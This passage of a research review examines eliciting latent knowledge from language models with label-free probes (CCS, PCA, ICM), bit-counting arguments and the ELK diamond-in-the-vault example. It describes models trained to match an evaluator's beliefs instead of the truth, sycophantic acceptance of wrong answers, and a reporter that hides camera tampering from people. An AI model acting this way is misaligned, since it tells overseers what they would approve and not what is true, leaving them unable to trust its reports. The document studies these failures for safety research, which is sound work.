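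The researchers fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets. Bob's errors follow a rule. In the addition task, for example, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 23 + 45 = 78 and rejects 23 + 45 = 68. The researchers called the easiest quarter of each dataset easy and the hardest quarter hard. For addition, difficulty depended on the size of the smaller number.

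The main test trained probes on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. The scores again measure the share of a gap recovered, here the gap in AUROC between a probe that has learned Bob's answers (0.53) and one that has learned the correct answers from Alice's prompts (0.87).

| Method | Training examples | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Best labelled probe | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
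| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| PCA | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS | All questions, with Alice and Bob | 15% |
| PCA | All questions, with Alice and Bob | 36% |

CCS and PCA used labels only to decide which side meant "true". They did much worse when trained on all the questions, including the hard ones used to test them. Mallen and colleagues conclude that these methods get no direct benefit from being unsupervised.

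That conclusion may be too broad, because the larger training set added Bob's prompts as well as hard questions. Bob's opinions, rather than the difficulty of the questions, may have caused the drop, since competing features of this kind misled label-free methods in other experiments. However, someone with a real collection of hard examples might have no way to remove such features from it.

The researchers also found that a few words naming the concept made unlabelled data much more useful with Mistral 7B. With the usual template, PCA trained on all the questions recovered 35% of the gap. When they varied the wording but ended every prompt with "Is the statement factually correct?", PCA recovered 67%. The labelled probe that did best in the main test fell to 65% with these prompts, though another labelled probe reached 78%. CCS improved less than PCA, from 23% to 39%. With varied wording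 and no such ending, neither PCA nor CCS recovered any of the gap. These results are for only one model.

In the later layers, labelled probes often tracked what the model was about to output, which for Bob meant the wrong answer. Alice's labels couldn't prevent this because her answers were both correct and what the model would output. To deal with this, Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer in which a probe got at least 95% of its best above-chance score on questions like those it had trained on. CCS and PCA rarely followed Bob's output, and their scores on easy questions better predicted their scores on hard ones.

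The team also fitted a detector to Alice's easy questions, with no examples of errors. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. A detector like this might warn people that a model has entered an unfamiliar state, but it would not show which answers are wrong. The fine-tuning had taught these models to treat the two names very differently, which probably made the states easier to tell apart.

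The company's model might write insecure code whenever a prompt resembles the low-quality code in its training data. Mallen and colleagues suggest that a probe trained on code people can judge confidently might still detect vulnerabilities in this insecure code.

### Two concepts that fit every easy label

Alice's labels left it open whether a probe should find the truth or the model's output. The programmers' labels have a similar ambiguity, because "correct" and "what a programmer would say" agree on every short program:

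| Program | Is it correct? | Would a programmer approve it? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 lines, sound | Yes | Yes |
| 15 lines, obvious fault | No | No |
| 2,000 lines, sound | Yes | Yes |
| 2,000 lines, subtle fault | No | Yes |

Only the last row separates the two concepts, and the programmers can't label it correctly. More short programs don't help. Let $C$ be the hypothesis that the labels mark correct programs and $A$ the hypothesis that they mark programs a programmer would approve. Both predict every easy label perfectly, so by Bayes' rule

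$$\frac{P(C \mid \text{labels})}{P(A \mid \text{labels})} = \frac{P(C)}{P(A)}$$

Labels on easy examples rule out many features that would satisfy CCS, such as whether a question contains a digit, but they can't rule out a feature that matches the truth wherever people can check. Even a million such labels would leave the odds between that feature and the truth unchanged.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves two theorems about this problem. In one of its examples, a model learns to judge code from an engineer's labels. An "evaluator" rewards the model when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess. A model is honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable, and an "evaluation simulator" if it gives the answer the evaluator would believe. A model is robustly capable on a range of situations if it earns the highest expected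 reward in all of them.

Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make learnable mistakes during training, meaning that on some question the best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from the best guess about the truth. Every robustly capable model is then dishonest, because matching the verdict is rewarded more than telling the truth. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. A model that scored 56.7% on a mathematics contest fell to about 50% after it was trained to imitate one that scored 51.3%.

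Theorem 5.2 covers evaluators who are always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation. If the training strategy is indifferent between models that are robustly capable on the training situations, it may produce an evaluation simulator. The proof is short:

1. Take two goals, giving the most probable answer and matching the evaluator.
2. During training the evaluator is always right, so the same answers are best for both goals.
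3. In the other situation, the goals call for different answers.
4. A model that pursues the second goal everywhere is robustly capable in training, so an indifferent strategy may produce it.

The theorems concern questions about the value of a variable, and they assume that people and the model share a set of variables. Theorem 5.1 also requires a single decision that affects only the reward, and an environment in which the best choice depends on the circumstances. It holds for almost all such environments.

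Theorem 5.2 is weaker than the title suggests. It shows that an indifferent strategy may go wrong but doesn't give a probability, so the risk could be one in two or one in a billion. Real training also isn't indifferent, because it tends to find simple solutions first. "Correct" might be simpler than a detailed account of what a particular programmer would miss, or it might be more complicated, if judging a long program takes more work than guessing how it looks to people. A strategy could also use the model's activations to prefer an honest model. If an evaluator's mistakes are random, Theorem 5.1 doesn't apply, since a model can't learn to predict them.

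Neither theorem covers CCS or ICM, which don't reward a model for matching an evaluator's verdicts. That doesn't make those methods safe, because they have a wider underdetermination problem of their own.

### Obvious truths and surprising ones

Researchers can test which concept a model picks up by asking questions whose true answer differs from the plausible one. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), whose lead author also led the work on ICM, did this in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* as part of a set of deliberately small, inexpensive tests. They showed base models labelled claims that are obviously true or false, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. They then asked about claims that sound wrong but are true, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, or that sound right but are false. One test had 8 labelled claims and 287 surprising truths, and another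 had 100 labelled claims and 277 common misconceptions.

The researchers ran these tests on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining. The models switched repeatedly between tracking what is true and tracking what sounds true, whereas the researchers expected steady progress under the usual picture of pretraining. A model may get a surprising claim wrong because it hasn't learned the fact, but that doesn't easily explain why accuracy drops and then recovers.

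Their arithmetic test shows most clearly how suddenly a model can switch between concepts. The labelled examples were subtractions and additions whose answers ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the model could either work out the next problem or continue the count. OLMo 3 32B got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. Larger models followed the intended concept more often, but they too switched on harder tasks. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the switching but did not eliminate it.

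The prompts in the truth tests named the concept with the words "True or False?" and included easy labelled examples. The models still sometimes answered according to plausibility rather than truth.

Given these results, people also have to choose the checkpoint. After the same further training in mathematics, an OLMo checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3% on graduate-level science questions, while one from 4.9 trillion scored 29.8%. The researchers had picked the better checkpoint using their small tests. A test like this for truth needs claims that mislead people but whose answers somebody has established. Researchers can collect past misconceptions, but not the ones that everybody still believes.

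### Describing the evaluator

Another way to separate "correct" from "what the labeller would say" is to tell the model about the labeller. Harris, Corra and colleagues (*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, 2026) described the evaluator in each training prompt, then asked the model for answers that would satisfy a stricter evaluator than any it had seen.

In the arithmetic experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. If the answer was wrong, saying so earned 1 point and agreeing earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. After training the model, the researchers gave it a description of an evaluator with no suggestibility. The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% after training without evaluator descriptions, and its accuracy was 73.8% instead of 51.5%. However,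 three of the nine runs failed, leaving the model as sycophantic as before.

In their other experiment, the team trained a model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. The results were unbiased 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without the labels. The original model, before training on these articles, reached 82.0%, so the labels prevented only part of the drop.

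This approach requires people to know how their own judgement goes wrong. The researchers knew how suggestible the evaluator was because they had set its suggestibility themselves. A programmer could truthfully write "this reviewer spent five minutes and didn't run the code", but couldn't describe a kind of fault that no reviewer has noticed.

### Mixing easy labels with unlabelled hard examples

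Canavan and colleagues hoped that each source would make up for what the other lacks. Unlabelled hard examples would show which concepts are prominent in the task, and easy labels would exclude the irrelevant ones. Their simplest combination trains a single probe on both:

$$L = w_1 L_{\text{CCS}}(\text{hard, unlabelled}) + w_2 L_{\text{supervised}}(\text{easy, labelled})$$

The first term is the usual CCS loss, the second penalises wrong answers to the easy questions, and the weights set how much each counts.

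Their other combination starts with many probes, either random ones or directions found by PCA in the hard examples. It adds up their scores, giving more weight to probes with a higher AUROC on the easy questions. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 counts about 20 times as much as one with 0.6. For comparison, the researchers tried an ensemble without easy labels. Each new probe counted positively if it agreed with the ensemble so far on more than half the examples, and negatively if it didn't.

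The combined methods sometimes beat the simpler ones and resisted some distracting features, but none did so reliably. When the data mixed mathematics with political opinions, a PCA ensemble weighted by easy labels was also worse at ranking the mathematics solutions. When nearly all the command sequences were safe, adding them to the easy labels made the results worse. No combined method matched the 0.87 that easy labels alone achieved with the larger model.

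The easy task, comparing two numbers, may have been too different from judging political claims or spotting malware to test the idea fairly. Adding more kinds of easy statement made little difference in early trials. Hase's team took easy and hard questions from the same or closely related subjects, and using the company's short programs as the easy examples would be closer to that. But even a good combination of labelled easy examples and unlabelled hard ones would not rule out a concept such as "a programmer would approve this" if it fitted the easy labels and was consistent and prominent in the long programs.

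### Transfer that nobody can check

Some developers hope AI agents will do much of the research on aligning later systems. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute examine whether training agents on easier tasks could prepare them for research that people are bad at judging. Their example of a hard task is designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. An easier substitute is predicting the results of existing honesty tests.

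The two tasks look alike, and an agent that is good at prediction may well have learned what drives a model's behaviour. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, the agent has learned to predict the results of flawed tests. Nobody can measure how well the skill transfers to the hard task, because that would require judging the agent's work on it. Bowkis and colleagues also reject models' success at tasks without clear criteria, such as writing, as evidence of transfer. People can judge writing fairly well, so the success may come from human feedback instead.

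They think researchers could either learn enough about generalization to predict when it will work or find better ways to evaluate the hard task itself. In the meantime, they recommend practising on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and on finished research that is too recent for the model to have seen.

Nobody can check on the hard task whether training on easy labels has worked, but this objection applies equally to label-free methods. It is a reason to avoid relying on any untested transfer, so it doesn't favour using unlabelled examples.

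### Cost, control and failure

If a short program takes five minutes to check and a long one takes a day, labelling 500 short programs takes about a week of work, and labelling 500 long ones takes about two years. A label-free method instead uses a description of the task, which takes almost no work to write, and unlabelled long programs, which a software company has plenty of. The method may need more computing time, and somebody has to choose its settings, which is hard to do well without any labels, so a developer would probably still want some labelled short programs.

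Labels give people more control than a description does when they can judge the examples. The programmers may find it hard to say when clumsy code becomes wrong, but they can still mark examples. If the company decides that a correct but very slow program should count as a failure, they can relabel the slow ones. With a description, they would edit the sentence and hope that the labels changed to match. When Canavan's team named a different concept for political statements, the labels barely changed. But anybody can read a description and object to it, while few people would read 500 labels to work out what policy they imply.

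The failures also differ in how easily programmers can detect them. A label-free method that has learned to favour tidiness will probably make mistakes on short programs too, where a programmer can catch them. A model that has learned what programmers approve will pass every such check, because its mistakes are the ones programmers miss. Easy labels are therefore better at preventing crude errors, such as favouring tidiness, than at revealing that a model has learned what programmers approve.

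Because the two approaches tend to fail in different ways, the company could run both, and its programmers could spend a day checking a long program when the two verdicts differ. Mallen and colleagues point out that a method can be useful without being more accurate than other sources if its errors are different. Agreement would be weaker evidence than disagreement, since both verdicts come from the same base model, and the same error about the program or the meaning of "correct" could affect both.

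## Where the information in the labels comes from

A label-free method can produce thousands of mostly correct labels. The information in them must come from the specification, the unlabelled examples or the base model. Counting this information in bits gives a rough idea of how much each source contributes, which bears on the dispute over whether the specification provides the hard part of supervision.

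### Counting the bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. N yes/no labels therefore hold at most N bits, and fewer if one answer is more common. If 99% of a set of command sequences are safe, each label holds about 0.08 bits on average.

Suppose a dataset contains 5,000 claims, made by stating 2,500 comparisons in both directions. Each claim uses the wording that Wen and colleagues used for their assistant, "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B".

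| Part of the count | Bits |
|---|---|
| Total in the 5,000 labels | At most 5,000 |
| Removed by the rule that a claim and its reverse get opposite labels | 2,500 |
| Supplied by the 11 words of the claim | At most 187 |
| Left for the base model to supply by reading the replies | Up to 2,500, less what the claim supplies |

The figure for the claim assumes a vocabulary of about 131,000 words, so identifying each word takes 17 bits. The rule always removes N/2 bits, but those bits contain no information about which reply is better. People doubled the number of claims by stating each comparison twice, and the rule only undoes that doubling.

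Real labels contain errors, which lowers the total information. If 80% of the labels are right, and the two replies are equally likely to be better, each label carries at least 0.28 bits about the right answer. The 2,500 comparisons then carry about 700 bits, which is still several times what the claim could hold.

Counting information in bits does not distinguish knowledge that can be worked out from knowledge that must be learned. In mathematics, the answer follows from the question, so a perfect reasoner would need no further information, and the base model mostly contributes an ability to work things out. To give the length of a day on Mercury, the model must have read the answer or something that implies it. Bits also do not measure importance. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) leaves only one bit unspecified, which side of the probe means "true", but a wrong choice can turn good answers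 into their opposites.

### How few bits can pick out a concept

A description can be short if the model has already learned the concept. If a base model assigned equal probability to a million readings of a task, 20 bits would be enough to pick one, since 2²⁰ is about a million.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues argue in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) that one yes/no label can provide many bits of information about which rule applies. Suppose a learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and only one of them predicts "yes" for a certain example. If the label is "yes", the learner can discard the other 1,023 rules and gains 10 bits. But the label will nearly always be "no", which eliminates only one rule, so the average gain is about 0.01 bits. No yes/no label can provide more than one bit on average. A teacher who knows the rule could pick the revealing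 example, but then the choice of example also carries information.

Their measure of what a model learns from labels is more useful here. Imagine a sender who has the labels and a receiver who has only the questions, each with a copy of the same model. The sender transmits the labels one by one, in a code based on the model's current predictions, and both train their copies on each label as it arrives. A label to which the model gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. The excess description length is the total cost minus what the fully trained model would need for equally many new labels:

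$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i) \; - \; n \cdot L_{\text{test}}$$

Here $p_{i-1}$ is the model's prediction just before it receives label $i$, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average number of bits needed to encode a new label using the trained model. If sending 1,000 labels takes 700 bits, and sending another 1,000 with the trained model would take 600, the model has learned 100 bits of information that help with new cases.

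Random labels should score about zero, because they don't help predict new ones. Randomly labelled examples can still raise accuracy by showing the format of a task. Donoway and colleagues treat the format as a separate component that a model learns quickly.

Some researchers expect that eliciting an ability a model already has takes few bits of information, while teaching it a new one takes many. In experiments they summarise from a companion paper, first teaching a model a skill such as multiplication reduced the information needed for a later task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

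*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* reports that three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without any adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) was enough to raise the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. That size excludes the model itself, which matters far more than the program. The best result with the smaller Olmo3-7B was 67.6% after pretraining and 1.1% starting from random weights.

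The 545-byte figure covers only the finished program, not the solved problems the researchers used or the many settings they tried to find their programs. The shortest programs are mostly compressed prompts, and the compression saves space on whatever the model could have predicted. So a very short specification can still depend on a long search that used correct answers.

### Coherence as compression

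Qiu and colleagues try to explain why methods such as ICM and bootstrapping work at all. Their central quantity, coherence, is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a whole set of answers:

$$\chi = \sum_{n} \log_2 P(a_n \mid a_1, \dots, a_{n-1}) = \log_2 P(a_1, a_2, \dots)$$

Their example concerns the sauces a person uses on burgers and fries. The model's beliefs are as follows:

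| | Burger: mayonnaise | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fries: mayonnaise | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fries: ketchup | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Fries: other | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

Mayonnaise is the least likely answer to each question separately, with a probability of 0.3 against 0.35 for each alternative. But mayonnaise for both is the most likely combination. Its coherence is log₂ 0.3, or −1.74, compared with log₂ 0.175, or −2.51, for mustard with ketchup.

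These numbers are also description lengths. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression technique, needs about $-\log_2 P$ bits to store something with probability $P$. Mayonnaise on both therefore takes 1.74 bits, and mustard with ketchup takes 2.51. The most coherent set of answers is the one that takes the fewest bits to store using the model's probabilities.

ICM scores answers slightly differently, by predicting each one from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. The combination with mayonnaise on both gets 0, the maximum, because each answer makes the other certain. If only one person in 100 ate that way, it would still get 0, but its coherence would drop to −6.64 and another combination would be more coherent. Mutual predictability can therefore favour an unusual set of answers that would not be chosen for coherence. A real base model is rarely so certain, so the wording of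 the prompt still affects ICM's score.

### What Qiu and colleagues prove

One of their theorems shows that coherent answers are less likely to fit a labelled sample by luck. Suppose people check a set of answers on $N$ randomly chosen questions. With probability $1 - \delta$, the accuracy on those questions differs from the accuracy on all questions by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

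This guarantee is very loose. If the model predicts each of 5,000 answers with a probability of 0.9 given the earlier ones, storing them all takes 760 bits. People would then have to check about 76,000 randomly drawn questions to be 95% confident that the two accuracies are within 10 points of each other. The formula gives no guarantee when there are no labels.

The main theorem concerns the choice of prior, meaning the probabilities used to measure description length. It covers methods that maximise accuracy on some labelled questions minus a penalty for long descriptions. In outline, it gives a lower bound of the form

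$$\text{accuracy} \ge A - c \cdot \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$$

where $P$ is the prior, $Q$ is the true distribution of answers, and $A$ and $c$ are essentially independent of the prior. The KL term counts the bits wasted, on average, by using a code designed for $P$ on answers that really come from $Q$. If the sauce table is right but a model gives mayonnaise on both a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.3, and spreads the rest evenly, it wastes about 0.22 bits per person. A prior closer to the truth wastes fewer bits and so has a better guaranteed minimum.

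The proof assumes a tiny $\delta$, so the guarantee is about extremely unlucky samples. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a better lower bound may not improve results in practice, and they haven't compared their penalty with alternatives. Language models also meet the theory's assumptions only approximately, because the order of the examples affects their predictions.

Neither theorem covers a method that uses no labelled questions. For that case, Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximising coherence alone, with a prior that has already learned from labelled data, is equivalent to the penalised method if the number of unlabelled questions is right. Their argument is heuristic and assumes, among other things, that a model's total training loss depends roughly linearly on how many answers it gets right.

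### People wrote the text behind the prior

According to the conjecture, the labels came in during pretraining. Qiu and colleagues therefore call the whole pipeline semi-supervised, meaning it combines labelled and unlabelled data, even though the search itself uses no labels. People wrote much of the training text. For example, someone who explained on a web page why a broken mirror doesn't bring bad luck supplied something much like a label, years before anyone wrote the test question.

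The pretraining text may contain the test answers. Wen and colleagues couldn't rule this out for the Llama models because they had no access to that text. They say the data for their Claude assistant were certainly not in its pretraining text.

The theorem favours a prior close to the distribution of correct answers, but pretraining brings a model close to what people write. The two differ wherever people often write something false. Qiu and colleagues reply that a conspiracy theory contradicts so much of the training text that it will usually be less coherent than the truth. But they also say this works only if the true answers take fewer bits than an average set of answers drawn from the prior. Otherwise, the theorem guarantees nothing and the search may settle on a coherent falsehood. Checking the condition requires the true answers, and even if they meet it, the search could choose false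 answers that take fewer bits still.

One of their experiments suggests that coherence can reveal falsehoods that a weak judge would miss. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems, and others meant to be wrong but convincing. A model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it judged them directly. But the honest solutions scored higher when the researchers measured how much seeing the other solutions in a group helped the same model predict each one. However, GPT-5 wrote these falsehoods on request, and a widespread human misconception may be much more consistent with related claims.

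They also compared priors by using each one to score the coherence of eight other models' answers, then checking whether the models with more coherent answers ranked higher on LMArena, a public leaderboard. As the priors grew larger, the trend was most favourable for base models and least favourable for chat models. The rankings come from people's votes, so this is weak evidence about truth.

### Why data alone can't identify the concept

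An older result shows why some prior is unavoidable. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) studied methods that try to recover the separate factors behind a set of images, such as an object's position and colour.

Suppose two factors behind a set of images, position $u$ and colour $v$, are independent and both follow the standard bell curve. Then $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(u-v)/\sqrt{2}$ are also independent and follow the same curve. The two mixtures could have produced the same images just as often as $u$ and $v$, so no number of unlabelled images can show which pair is position and colour and which is a blend of both.

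Locatello and colleagues prove that for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many alternative sets of factors fit the data equally well, with each new factor depending on all the old ones. They conclude that learning the intended factors without labels requires built-in assumptions about both the model and the data. The theorem doesn't rule out success in practice, since real data may have a structure that suitable assumptions can exploit.

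Their experiments suggest that finding such assumptions is hard. They trained more than 12,000 models using six methods on seven datasets. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers couldn't identify the good models without labels.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves a similar result about CCS. Many features fit its rule, so the choice between them must depend on something else. But a pretrained language model brings much stronger assumptions to a task than a randomly initialised image model, and people can describe what they want in a prompt. Both theorems show that the data don't determine the concept, but they leave open whether it is selected mainly by people or by the model's prior.

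### The argument over the hard part

The case that the specification carries the hard part of supervision runs as follows:

1. The unlabelled examples fit many concepts equally well.
2. A base model represents many of those concepts, including other people's mistaken opinions.
3. Something must therefore select the intended concept, and the specification is the only means people have left.
4. Selecting the concept is the hard part, because the model can apply it once it has been selected.

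The theorems support the claim about the examples, and the experiments with Alice's opinions partly support the claim about the model. The weak point is the step from "something must select the concept" to "people must select it". A prior can favour the intended concept by itself, as when the word "harmless" was enough to select the sensible labels over their mirror image. Selection also may not always be the hard part. In the task with the blog posts, anyone could have named the concept, but the human annotators applied it poorly.

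The prior supplies most of the information in the labels, since they contain far more information than the words and rules people write, and the same words would be useless to an untrained model. The opposing case concludes that the hard part must therefore come from the prior. But the rest isn't necessarily easy to specify, because a few bits can be very difficult to get right, as the 545-byte program shows.

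A better way to judge the two cases is to change one input and keep the other fixed:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification: a random word after each film review | Chinchilla | Accuracy fell to 50% | *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* |
| Specification: an instruction to read literally | Mistral-7B, with PCA | Accuracy rose from 66% to 79% | Laurito and colleagues |
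| Specification: no consistency rule | Llama 3.1 70B, with ICM on Alpaca | Nearly always one label for every example | Wen and colleagues |
| Model: pretrained instead of random weights | GSM8K and the methods of adapting the model | Best accuracy rose from 1.1% to 67.6% | *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* |
| Model: a slightly later checkpoint of OLMo 3 32B | Arithmetic prompts | Accuracy fell from 81% to 0% | *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* |

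Some of these tests used labelled examples, so they show what the two inputs can do in general, not how much a particular label-free method relies on each. Changing either input can ruin the result, so it is pointless to assign each a percentage of the credit.

The table does count against the extreme version of each view. One model switched to a different concept after about 1% more training while the prompts stayed the same, so the specification didn't select the concept alone. The prior wasn't enough by itself either, because a stray "Banana" hid a distinction that the model still represented.

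The prior seems to supply nearly everything needed to apply a concept, but selecting the concept depends on both the prior and the specification. A short phrase is enough when the prior already favours the concept people want. When it favours a different one, naming the intended concept may not help, as Canavan and colleagues found when factual correctness competed with political leaning. People then have to change the examples or remove the competing concept, which can take knowledge they don't have. Testing several specifications on several models, with the same questions and method, would show how often each situation arises.

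### What more labels add

Shrivastava and colleagues found that much larger training sets added about 10 points with golden labels but did little for the label-free methods they tested. Keeping the labels fixed prevented collapse, but even then the stronger methods did no better on the larger set than on the small one.

Counting bits helps explain this. Another 28,000 golden labels can add as many as 28,000 bits of outside information. A model that labels the same examples itself uses only the questions, the specification and what it has already learned, so its labels contain no new information about the answers. Training on them can still make existing knowledge easier to use, but that benefit apparently runs out early.

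It isn't clear what the model learned from the golden labels to gain those 10 points. Training on them may have improved its mathematics, which no description of the task could have done. The model may also have learned conventions that people could have put into words, such as whether a solution with a faulty step counts as correct when its final answer is right. Adding those conventions to the prompt and repeating the comparison would show how much of the gap comes from an incomplete description.

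## Questions framed in human concepts as a limit on superhuman use

People can add a convention to a prompt only if they can put it into words. A label-free method starts from a question that people wrote, so it can produce only an answer to that question, regardless of how much other knowledge the model contains.

The need to frame questions in human concepts is hardly a limit when people can ask a clear question but can't answer it well, such as which of two blog posts was written by a man. It is more of a limit when a familiar concept becomes vague in an unfamiliar situation. Most people know what "the same chair" means, but the meaning is less clear if someone replaces the chair one piece at a time. And if a model draws a distinction for which people have no concept, they can't ask about it directly.

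### Better answers to a question people can ask

Wen and colleagues chose the blog-post task to study an ability in which base models far exceed people. The posts came from the Blog Authorship Corpus, whose bloggers had reported their own gender. ICM's consistency rule was that if post A was more likely than post B to be written by a man, then B could not also be more likely than A.

For comparison, the researchers hired five freelance annotators, all native speakers with a lot of experience in reading and writing. Their accuracy was 60% on 100 test examples and 53.8% on 48 training examples. ICM reached 79.7%, golden labels 80.5% and labels from GPT-4o 77.0%.

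The 60% human figure may understate how accurate the five annotators could be together. The 53.8% seems to be an average of individual judgements, since it matches 129 out of 240 judgements but no whole number out of 48. If the 60% is also such an average, and the annotators' errors were independent, a majority vote among the five would be right about 68% of the time, which is still well below 80%.

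The task is a weak stand-in for the questions that motivate these methods, because the researchers had a record of every blogger's gender. They used it to measure ICM's accuracy at 80%, and Shrivastava's team later used it to find that their own run had reached only 60%. Without the record, both runs would still have produced a full set of labels, but neither team could have measured their accuracy.

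It's also unclear whether ICM's labels answer "Did a man write this?" or "Does this sound like a man?" The two questions have the same answer for most posts, so a model could do well on the task by applying fairly accurate stereotypes. ICM can't just have copied ordinary readers' judgement, since it did much better than they did. But Wen and colleagues didn't separately test posts by women that sound as if a man wrote them.

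Mathematicians can ask much more exact questions. The invariant subspace problem, for example, is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. Roughly, this means whether every well-behaved linear transformation of such a space keeps some smaller part of the space within itself. Every term has an exact definition, so asking the question in human concepts does no harm.

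A label-free method could mark a mathematical claim True or False, but it would give no argument that anyone could check. To be sure of the answer, mathematicians would need a proof that they could read themselves or, if it was written formally, run through a computer proof checker.

### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) give the example of whether a diamond is safe, a question that is clear to people but may not be clear to a model. An AI system guards the diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A prediction model forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out actions whose forecasts look good to people. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and tamper with the camera so that the forecast video looks just as good. To forecast that video, the model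 must in some sense have predicted the tampering.

People would like to ask the model whether the diamond is still there. They think of its location in categories such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "out of the country", but the model might store what is at each position $(x, y, z)$. To answer honestly, a program would then have to search the positions for the diamond and look up which human category its position belongs to. Christiano and colleagues call a reporter that works this way a "direct translator". A "human simulator" instead works out what a person who saw the actions and the forecast video would believe.

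They call the search for the right translation "ontology identification". An ontology is the set of concepts a person or model uses to describe the world. They define the problem for a model that predicts by probabilistic inference over its own variables, so that the main difficulty is matching those variables to human ones.

Once the prediction model is large enough, a preference for simplicity in training can select the wrong reporter, a simulator instead of the direct translator. For smaller models the translator seems simpler, because it only has to define each human concept in the model's terms, whereas a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the simulator stays the same size as the prediction model grows, while the translator may have to grow too. If the model describes the world in terms of fields, for example, a translator that counts the people in a room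 has to build up from fields to atoms, molecules, solid objects and finally people. Christiano and colleagues see more hope in penalising computing time, because the translator can reuse inferences that the model has already made.

They worry most about messy mismatches, where much of the model's processing corresponds to no concept a person would recognise. They don't think a neat mismatch between solid objects and atoms is very likely in practice. In 2021 they didn't know whether ontology identification was 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

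A label-free method applied to the sentence "The diamond is in the vault" has a similar problem, because "A person watching the video would believe the diamond is in the vault" obeys the same rule about opposite answers. Unlike the imagined prediction model, language models learned from human text and had to represent how people use words like "diamond" and "vault". That makes a translation easier to find, but it also means they have been trained extensively to predict what people believe.

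### When the question maps to nothing in the model

Friedl and colleagues, who proved that training on an evaluator's feedback can produce a model that merely matches the evaluator, set this difficulty aside by assuming that the people and the model share the same variables and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. Their definition of honesty, under which an honest answer is the one the model considers most probable, depends on this assumption. If a question is about a variable that isn't in the model's picture of the world, no answer has a probability, so the definition can't classify any answer as honest or dishonest. Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would be in that case but don't settle it.

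An example from Christiano and colleagues suggests a partial answer. In it, people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the model has information about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would want the model to answer that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that people use "miasma" to explain. If a poisoner had used the guest list to choose victims, the pattern would be a coincidence and the model should answer that there was no miasma. They regard the choice between these answers as a matter for philosophy rather than machine learning.

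Answering True to a question about miasma could still mislead people into airing the room instead of isolating the sick. A better answer would be that miasma doesn't exist, but something did pass from guest to guest. A method that allows only True and False can't give that answer, or any other outside its candidate set.

With a vague concept, the trouble is that a question maps to several things in the model. Suppose someone asks whether a chair is the same one they sat on a minute ago:

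| What happened in that minute | Same material? | Continuous history? | Same appearance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone swapped it for an identical chair | No | No | Yes |
| Someone replaced it piece by piece | No | Arguably | Yes |

All three readings agree about ordinary chairs, so no number of ordinary examples can show which one people mean. People may never have decided which one they mean for the chair replaced piece by piece. A label-free method would still return an answer, which would look like a discovery even though it settled a question of definition for them.

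Christiano and colleagues suggest asking why the chair looks the same. The answer "because nothing has happened to it" is clearly false after either replacement, whatever "same" means. They call this approach "narrow elicitation", which means asking only questions that people already understand and that would be unambiguous to anyone who knew the facts. They think this may be enough for safety, because if it has become unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, and people don't need to settle the borderline case to know that.

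### How much the concepts overlap

How often these problems arise depends on how similar models' concepts are to people's. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, the structure of the world makes some ways of summarising it more useful than others. A tank of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but a distant observer can learn nearly everything that matters about it from its temperature, pressure and volume. If most systems are like this, people and machines should arrive at many of the same concepts, including those of everyday objects such as chairs and diamonds. The argument is less convincing for concepts like "harmless", which depend on what people care about.

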